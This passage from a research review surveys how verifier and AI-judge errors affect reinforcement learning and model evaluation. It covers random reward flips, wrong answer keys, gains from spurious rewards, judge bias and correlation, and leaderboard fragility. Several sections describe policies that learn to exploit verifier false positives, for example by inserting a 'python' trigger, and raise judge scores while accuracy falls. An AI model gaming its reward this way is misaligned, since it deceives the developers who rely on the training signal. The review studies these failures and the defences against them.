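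This may be why Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found no clear loss from flipping 10% of individual verdicts. The policy kept 91% of the gain in one run and 106% in the other. The study trained a small OLMo model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Accuracy reached only 44% even with a perfect verifier, so groups in which every answer was right were probably less common.

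Hou also used the same faulty verifier to choose the best of 32 answers from the untrained model. Flipping 10% of its verdicts removed 43% of the possible gain. On a hard question with one right answer among 32, the verifier accepts about three wrong ones, so choosing at random among the accepted answers finds the right one 27% of the time. Selection depends on a few verdicts, so the errors don't average out as they do over the thousands of verdicts used in training.

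Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems after replacing some or all of the correct answers in the answer key with wrong ones that the same model had produced. No error rate they tested was clearly harmless. The trained model's accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the answers replaced and 9.8 points lower with all of them replaced.

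Earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses from training on a dataset whose answers were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang checked that dataset and found at least 16% of the answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software hadn't recognized a right answer in a different format.

The two papers' results are compatible because the papers studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random reversals each time a problem came up, about 33 times per problem in a full run, so the correct verdicts outweighed the reversed ones. A wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdicts every time the problem comes up, so repetition doesn't offset them.

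The wrong keys were also answers that the policy was already likely to give, so it earned about 2.5 times as much reward on the wrong keys as on the correct ones. Suppose that in a group of 16, eight answers are right, four match the wrong key and four are wrong in other ways. The four matching answers get an advantage of +1.73, and the eight right ones get −0.58.

The results differ less than the titles suggest. At a rate of 10%, whole-group reversals and wrong keys both lowered performance by around 1 point. At 50%, the reversals did more damage than the wrong keys, although the models and tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Wrong keys probably did limited harm because each one rewards a mistake on a single question, so a model can't earn rewards on every question through one habit, as it could with "python".

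Even so, the model trained only on wrong answer keys did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box. It scored higher than the untrained model with one attempt per question but solved fewer questions with several attempts.

Errors already in a dataset can be more common than the ones researchers add. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 62% of them. Five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

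### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi reconcile many other conflicting results in the same way. In their review, random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that a policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and other systematic errors do gradual or limited damage. They took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues and applied it to a wider set of studies, so their review isn't independent evidence for it.

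In practice, programs that compare answers with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers. On mathematics problems, they reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average, but at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. AI verifiers accept wrong answers more often. On one mathematics benchmark, an AI verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

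In one study, incomplete programming tests produced false positives that the policy couldn't exploit. They raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. In other studies, the verifier's errors grew during training. In one, a weak AI judge graded medical answers against a rubric, and the share of newly credited criteria that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%. Some responses with no useful content can also fool AI judges into accepting them.

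Plesner and colleagues saw a similar decline when they replaced the programming tests with AI judges that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. They did only one run with each judge and didn't establish whether the policy was exploiting a particular error.

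How much random error a policy can tolerate depends partly on the model, and some results don't fit the broad pattern. The Llama model collapsed with 30% of its rewards flipped, but a Qwen model in the same study still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips.

In one study, randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The study used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, and with either one, noise that only slows learning can also lower the final score. Training also ran without clipping, the usual limit on how much one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping raised the score with flipped rewards by about 6 points, so the lack of clipping caused some of the loss.

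*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power makes up for a faulty verifier, as the theory of Rad and colleagues implies. It trained small Qwen models on school mathematics with errors injected into the reward, and varied the number of answers sampled per question. The gap in accuracy between training with and without the errors persisted even with much more computing power.

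The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several central results each rest on a single training run. Gupta and Joshi found no training experiments on verifier errors in long tasks for AI agents, although researchers have audited the verifiers for such tasks.

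### Gains from random rewards

Heavy reliance on Qwen is a problem because some Qwen models improve even when the rewards contain no information. In the experiment mentioned earlier, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, which is 74% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. If training with a noisy verifier produced the same share of the gain on this model and benchmark, that wouldn't show that the model had learned anything from the verifier's verdicts.

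One possible explanation is that training only made the model more likely to recall answers it had memorized. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards, rewards only for wrong answers and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model couldn't have seen. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

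*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also points to memorization. Rewarding incorrect answers improved Qwen3-8B's results on six benchmarks but didn't help a Llama model or an OLMo model. The evidence is indirect because the three models differ in many ways besides what they may have memorized.

Other researchers emphasize the training method or the strength of the model. The original study suggested that clipping favors habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the form of code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how random the policy's outputs are. Less randomness can raise scores. When Egashira and colleagues lowered the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 53.3%. That increase was about half of the gain from training with a perfect verifier.

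Memorized benchmark answers can't explain all of the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from training saved versions of an OLMo model on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs reached 59% to 77.5% and account for most of that gain. Across twelve versions from the later stage of the model's original training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

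Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on the same recorded answers and random rewards. With one set of answers, the version from slightly later in the original training gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference, so it must come from the models. They suggest that random updates sometimes strengthen a useful skill the model already has but seldom uses.

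The cause is still in dispute, but the results show that a higher benchmark score after training doesn't prove that the reward was informative, especially if the benchmark is older than the model. Gupta and Joshi recommend using newer problems and more than one family of models, and comparing the results with those from training on random rewards and on rewards for correct formatting alone. Mao and colleagues' results show why new problems aren't enough without the random-reward comparison.

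### Which corrections worked against which errors

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) derives two ways to do this. One of them, the "backward" correction, uses the same formula as CleanRM, but on rewards instead of labels, and it has the same weakness when J is small.

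The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate. A developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small AI verifier. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gains with real verifiers were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) makes a similar correction after estimating how often rewards flip. In tests with real reward models, it gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics. Both methods adjust the advantages after GRPO calculates them. Adjusting the rewards beforehand would have no effect, because GRPO's rescaling would cancel the change.

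These methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. When Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong answer keys, it still didn't restore the lost accuracy. Knowing that half of the keys are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Nobody has tested either method against a trigger the policy can exploit, and there is reason to doubt they would help, because they adjust all accepted answers in a group equally. A made-up program containing "python" would still get as much reward as a right answer.

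| Correction | Errors it helped with | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for known error rates | Random flips; right answers rejected for their format | Failed on wrong answer keys; no tests on exploitable triggers |
| Asking a small AI verifier to recheck rejected answers | Right answers that a rule-based checker rejected | Gained 2.6 to 2.8 points; no reported false-positive rate for the second verifier |
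| Correcting the answer keys | Wrong keys | Fixes only the examples that someone checks |
| Using a perfect verifier on some training steps | Plateaus and collapse | The policy usually keeps using the trigger |

A more accurate verifier doesn't always produce a much better policy. One AI verifier classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

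Egashira and colleagues tested the last method in the table. With a perfect verifier on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse with "python" took a perfect verifier on every second step. The policy usually learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and only the perfect one gave useful feedback. The method is therefore practical only where a developer can get nearly perfect verdicts for a substantial share of training. Only seven of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's review tested any defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used a single task or a few models.

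## Whether making judges more consistent makes them more accurate

A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still get many of them wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured position bias by presenting every pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a position bias above 0.10.

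| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Kappa with the correct answers, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.875 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.715 |

Of the 17 judges with repeated runs, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench and MiniMax M2.7 the least, yet MiniMax was far more accurate on JudgeBench. Across all 17, test-retest reliability on JudgeBench correlates only weakly with kappa (about 0.3). Without Qwen 3 8B the correlation is 0.6, so consistent judges tend to be more accurate, but the group is small enough for one exception to hide the pattern.

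The position flip rate is a much better guide, and its correlation with kappa is about −0.9. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a correlation of −0.96 between flip rate and accuracy for eight judges on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges. Part of this link is arithmetic, because when a pair has one right answer, a judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped must be wrong in at least one of the two orders. Qwen 3 8B changed 37% of its JudgeBench verdicts, so its error rate over both orders was at least 18%.

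### Ties and the gap between agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues also report that every judge's raw agreement with people on MT-Bench exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 points. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, and state that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. But if the three verdicts (A, B or a tie) are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.775. Chance then explains only about 7.5 points of the gap.

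Ties probably explain most of the rest. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement over all three verdicts. Agreement between human labelers on MT-Bench drops similarly when ties count. On RewardBench, which has no ties, correcting for chance explains most of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement there should give a kappa of about 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90. The low kappas on MT-Bench therefore mostly reflect disagreement about which pairs are ties. That disagreement matters less to a developer who only needs to know the winner when there is a clear one.

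Agreement with people's preferences doesn't guarantee accuracy on questions with right answers, either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

### What averaging removes

Averaging several judgments makes the result more consistent, but how much depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

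σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If r is 0, this is σ²/k, which keeps shrinking as the panel grows. If r is 1, it stays at σ² however many judges there are. In between, it can't fall below σ²r. Dividing σ² by the formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This number can't exceed 1/r. It also takes no account of a constant offset that all the judges share, which averaging can't remove.

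In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted any departure from their most common label as an error. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

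Kohli found similar numbers on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Comparing two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

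The last column is a demanding comparison, because finding the best judge requires the correct labels. A developer without them might pick any of the nine, and on MNLI the average judge was 67.5% accurate, 4.5 points below the panel. But Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Methods that weighted the judges by their estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap on any task. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456, and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

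Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't be the main cause, because even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they come from different companies, the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

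A panel with a higher effective number isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weak ones, the effective number was 3.83, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. The weak judges added independent votes but also many errors.

The average correlation can also be misleading. In one simulation, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that a group of position-biased judges was wrong together in some cases. With 20% of the labels altered, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number apparently rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet among the pairs with the strongest majorities, the share of correct verdicts dropped to 79%. Finding out which judges err together, and on what, is therefore worth doing as well as calculating the average.

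Counting correlated votes as separate evidence also makes error bars too narrow. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when every vote counted separately, but not when each pair of answers counted once. They recommend counting each pair once.

### Repeated votes from one judge

Across repeated runs of a single judge, the correlation between errors mostly measures the judge's consistency. If the judge always gives the same verdict on each item, the correlation is 1 and repeated runs provide no more information than a single run.

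Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between votes from Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, so five votes were worth no more than 1.05 independent votes. The smallest model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of whether voting can help, because the judge's accuracy with one vote was below 50%. Five independent votes at that accuracy would have produced a correct majority only 43% of the time. The small rise may be due to chance.

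A majority vote over repeated runs pushes a judge toward the verdict it usually gives on each item, which can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose one judge is right in 80% of runs on 70 items and in 30% of runs on another 30. A single run gets 65 of the 100 items right on average, while a majority over very many runs gets 70. A second judge is right in 90% of runs on 50 items and in 40% of runs on the other 50. Its single runs also get 65 right on average, but the majority gets only 50. Voting makes both judges almost perfectly consistent, but it makes the second one much less accurate. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary-checking task, majority votes made the judges slightly more accurate.

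### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Developers without correct labels often trust a verdict more if a model repeats it or several models agree on it. The evidence only partly supports this, and the degree of support varies considerably between models and tasks.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three people on a university course had collected the answers, sampling 50 for each of their questions. The rank correlation between how often a model gave its most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was lowest for the largest model, GPT-4.1, on the science questions, where strong agreement was hardly any evidence that an answer was right. In 77% of its sets of 50 answers to those questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed.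 The most common answer was right in 52% of those sets, compared with 48% overall.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reanalyzes these data, points out that each participant wrote their own prompts and that nobody recorded the exact model versions. But Ding found the same combination of high agreement and 48% accuracy in a smaller test that used one prompt and recorded the model version.

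Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, got a more favorable result with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took finance questions, altered them in up to ten ways, such as rewording them or shuffling the options, and checked whether the models' answers changed. They emphasize that 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent. However, about 90% of all answers were highly consistent, and their counts show how much that matters:

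| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Other answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All answers | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by a third. In 78% of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so a stricter consistency threshold would remove few of them. The researchers recommend labeling a small sample before relying on consistency in a new field, and the contrast with GPT-4.1 supports this advice.

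Those studies tested models that were answering questions rather than judging answers. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But both models' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, and Llama's correlation (0.275) was lower than Qwen's (0.340), so the more consistent judge was less accurate. The human scores are a little puzzling, because the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, which is remarkably high for open-ended answers.

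Agreement between different models is a sign of accuracy too, though a much weaker one than agreement between independent judges would be. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous pairs.

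Models from different companies sometimes make the same mistake. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a science question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases (67%), compared with the 31% expected from each model's usual wrong answers. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, since GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all rejected the official answer to 6 of the 46 questions.

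### Which biases can be estimated

A developer might try to measure a judge's stable bias and subtract it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone are enough to do this for position bias but not for a preference for long answers.

They extend the Bradley-Terry model with two biases. If the judge sees answer a first and answer b second, the log-odds that it picks a are

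θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, c is the judge's bonus for length, and κ is its bonus for the answer shown first. Suppose that, after averaging over both orders, a judge prefers a long answer to a short one with log-odds of 1, which means it picks the long one 73% of the time. At least three explanations fit equally well:

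| Explanation | Long answer's advantage in quality | Judge's bonus for length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long answer is better | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The answers are equally good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The long answer is worse | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The same problem arises with any number of answers. Adding an amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from the length bonus leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so more comparisons don't help separate quality from the bonus. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that every value of c fitted the data equally well. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the same two answers can appear in either order without changing their quality.

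Statistical software will still estimate the length bonus, but only by making an assumption, typically that length and quality are unrelated. In simulations, the correction did more harm than good once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold of between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. It did so because it removed too much real quality along with the bias.

Xu and colleagues propose two ways to supply the missing information. One is to show the judge the same content at two lengths, which directly measures how much the judge rewards length. The other is to try the correction on a few answers with trusted labels and keep it only if it improves agreement with those labels. In a test where length and quality were unrelated, correcting five cheap judges raised the share of the five best answers they identified by 20 to 32 percentage points. Correction didn't help the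 strongest judges, which had little length bias to remove.

This result casts doubt on an encouraging finding from the 21-judge audit. Norman and colleagues report that length had almost no correlation with any judge's verdicts, and conclude that length bias has become a much smaller concern. But a correlation across different answers can't separate length bias from differences in quality. Tests that hold the content fixed are less reassuring. GPT-4o-mini's correlation in the audit was only 0.010, yet in a test by Xu and colleagues it chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. It did mark down obvious filler. Using a fixed piece of padding, Yang and colleagues measured a length bias of about 0.13 in MiniMax's models and 0.55 in the smallest Qwen3 model.

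### Swapping answers and clarifying rubrics

Asking the judge for a verdict in both orders cancels a constant position bias, κ, because the bias favors one answer the first time and the other the second time. But the judge doesn't get better at recognizing the right answer. If its two verdicts conflict, the developer has a tie, and breaking it at random gives the right answer half the time.

Swapping the order of two answers prevents a system from winning just because its answers come first, and it shows which verdicts deserve less trust. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct answer 67.6% of the time and changed 38% of its verdicts after a swap. If it was right about half of the pairs on which its verdict changed, it was right about 78% of the others.

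A clearer rubric can improve accuracy as well as consistency, because it gives the judge new information about what people want. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model score each item 16 times and kept the first explanation that reached the score people had given. Another model turned those explanations into new rubrics with step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each score. Four models from different companies then scored stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot answers with both the old and new rubrics.

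| Criterion, and the model that wrote the explanations | Agreement among the four judges (ICC) | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight criteria, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.580 → 0.621 | 0.316 → 0.361 |
| How engaging a story is, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.883 → 0.810 | 0.303 → 0.380 |
| How complex a story is, gpt-oss-120b | 0.613 → 0.771 | 0.428 → 0.401 |

On average, the judges agreed more with each other and with people. For engagement, they agreed less with each other but more with people. The researchers suggest that the vague original rubric had led all four judges to the same biased reading. For complexity, a rubric based on another model's explanations made the judges agree more with each other but less with people, though other measures of agreement with people improved slightly. Results for single criteria are uncertain, but a developer who tested the rubrics only by how well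 the judges agreed with each other would have rejected the engagement rubric, which may have been a real improvement. In three of the five datasets, the researchers had removed items on which people strongly disagreed, so the gains apply mainly to fairly clear cases.

### One consistent judge or many noisy ones

Replacing many noisy raters with one consistent judge also concentrates errors on the same people or answers. Suppose five developers each use a judge that wrongly rejects 20% of good answers. If they all use the same consistent judge, the same 20% of good answers fail with all five developers. With five judges whose errors are independent, a good answer has only a 0.03% chance of failing with all of them.

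The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have made this argument about decisions such as hiring. One arbitrary rejection may do an applicant little harm, but if every employer uses the same arbitrary rule, it can shut the applicant out of a whole field. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have shown mathematically that firms sharing one algorithm can hire worse people overall than firms using separate methods, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each of those methods. Similarly, if many developers train their models on one AI judge that gives low scores to a dialect or an unusual but valid style of proof, all the models may learn to avoid it.

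The errors of five different AI judges would overlap more than one might hope. The table shows results for the example at several error correlations, calculated with the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use to predict the accuracy of repeated votes.

| Correlation between the five judges' errors | Chance that all five reject a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same consistent judge) | 20% |
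| 0.39 (AI judges on MNLI) | 3.7% |
| 0.12 (people on SNLI) | 0.5% |
| 0 (independent) | 0.03% |

Kohli estimates that ten human labels count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the task, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.17. This suggests that people's errors are less correlated than those of AI judges. But the study treated the label most people chose as correct, so any mistake that most people made counted as right.

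The main defense of a consistent judge is that stable errors are easier to find and fix. If a judge makes the same mistake on 5% of outputs, checking 59 random outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer can then reproduce the mistake, test a correction and apply it for every user at once, whereas a random error may not recur when someone investigates it. Zhu, for example, traced many of one judge's errors to a few checklist lines that needed rewriting.

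This advantage depends on someone checking the judge against labels that don't contain the same error. Human labels may contain it too if the developer has filtered out inconsistent annotators and the remaining ones agree because they share an opinion. The check also has to come early, because a policy in training may learn to exploit the error first. Hossain and colleagues needed about 100 trusted labels to adapt their voting methods to a new dataset, and they warn that a systematic bias in those labels could still distort the estimate of which judges err together.

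## Noise in decisions that rest on human or AI judgments

Developers usually combine hundreds or thousands of verdicts to decide which of two models is better, whether to release a model, or which research project to fund. This averages out much of the noise, but the decision can still depend on which judges were used.

### When a different judge picks a different winner

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether conclusions about AI systems survive a change of judge. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one human vote, covering nine systems and 33 pairings. Five AI judges from three companies compared the same answers in both orders, and Han and Kim recorded a tie if a judge's choice changed with the order. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis code in advance but dropped a sixth judge after seeing some results, for what they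 describe as a logistical reason.

Judges that disagree with people on single comparisons were still expected to rank the systems much as people do, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. The actual median was 0.67, and the judges differed greatly. The human votes gave a statistically significant winner (a "clear winner" in the table) for 23 pairs of systems.

| Judge | Same verdict in three repeats | Pairs of systems ranked differently from voters (of 36) | Clear winners that matched the voters' |
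|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of all five | – | 4 | 20 of 21 |

Flash-Lite confirmed all 23 of Haiku's conclusions, including the one that contradicted the voters. Luna confirmed only eight, reached the opposite conclusion on six and found no clear winner on nine. Seven of the eight conclusions that Haiku and Luna shared were right, so requiring both judges to agree filtered out most of Luna's errors, but it left 65% of the pairs without a conclusion. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

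Even with the largest samples of verdicts, the weaker judges, Opus and Luna, failed to reproduce the voters' preference on eight and 16 of the 23 pairs, respectively. Averaging had removed most of the noise in their verdicts, but their preferences still differed from the voters'. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the voters' preference on 22 pairs, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes.

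Han and Kim's data suggest that shared biases made the majority vote of five judges less accurate than the best single judges, though they didn't test this. Opus, Sonnet and Luna all favored Anthropic's systems more than voters did, and together they could outvote the other two judges. All five also rated the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did, so a majority vote among them couldn't correct that bias.

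Agreement with the voters is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Opus and Sonnet may have put more weight on correctness and less on presentation than casual users do. A single vote is also noisy. In a separate analysis that Han and Kim cite, the Arena team had twelve models judge 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

### Rankings with nearly tied leaders

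A few votes can decide which model leads a ranking. MIT News' *Study* describes a fast method that Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues developed to find the most influential votes. On one platform, removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed the top model. On another, which uses expert annotators and better prompts, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes. Many of the influential votes looked like mistakes, such as a misclick when one answer was clearly better.

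Those two votes were chosen because they mattered most, and losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top models were nearly tied. Suppose two equally good models have met 400 times. Luck alone will typically give one about 20 more wins than the other, so a lead that two votes can reverse is very weak evidence that one is better. Deleting mistaken votes wouldn't separate such models, and the platform could report a tie. The expert platform may have been more robust because of its voters, or because its leading models were further apart.

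Rankings also change because the tested models give different answers on different runs. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, gave eight models the same 105 math problems three times, in two languages and with two kinds of prompt. People checked the answers against known solutions, so no AI judge added noise. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in the opposite order from the ranking based on all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, and the researchers recommend at least two runs.

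This test makes single runs look unreliable and repeated runs look effective. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a reversal in any one pair was enough to count a ranking as unstable. The three-run ranking also includes the runs it is compared with, so an average of two of them will tend to match it. More runs did not change any of the statistically significant differences between models.

Repeating a test on the same problems adds less information than testing on new ones. The best model, Grok-4, was right in 79.7% of 315 attempts, with a reported 95% interval of 74.9% to 83.8%. But it attempted each of 105 problems three times and mostly got the same ones right each time. With a correlation of 0.77 between runs, the 315 attempts carry as much information as 315 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 124, independent ones. The 95% interval for performance on similar problems is then about 7 points either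 way instead of 4.5. The runner-up, o3-mini, was only 2.2 points behind.

### Experts who grade professional work

Expert graders disagree about as much as the crowdworkers described earlier. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable tasks, industry experts compared pieces of finished work. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with an expert about 66% of the time.

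OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on medical conversations. An AI grader decides whether each answer meets the criteria in a rubric, and researchers have compared such graders with physicians who judged the same criteria. The usual measure is the macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the criteria that both the grader and the physician marked as met, and FP and FN count those that only the grader or only the physician marked as met. The macro F1 averages this figure with the equivalent one for "not met", so a grader can't score well just by always giving the more common verdict.

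| Source of the figures | Grader | Grader with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) | GPT-4.1, the original grader | 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme |
| *MeditronFO* (2026) | Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| *JHealthBench-L* (2026) | Several, on 52 English cases | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |

The graders agree with physicians roughly as well as physicians agree with each other. The last two rows differ on which kind of agreement is higher, but the *MeditronFO* comparison is far larger, with 29,511 judgments. *JHealthBench-L* introduces the Japanese version of the benchmark, in which two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 rubric items (Cohen's kappa of 0.51).

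Two graders that match physicians about equally well can still give a model different scores. When *MeditronFO* regraded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench than OpenAI had published. On the full benchmark, however, it scored higher with low reasoning effort than OpenAI had reported with high effort. No single adjustment could make the two sets of scores comparable, so the researchers compared models only on scores from one grader.

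### Judging AI safety research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the research proposal that experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

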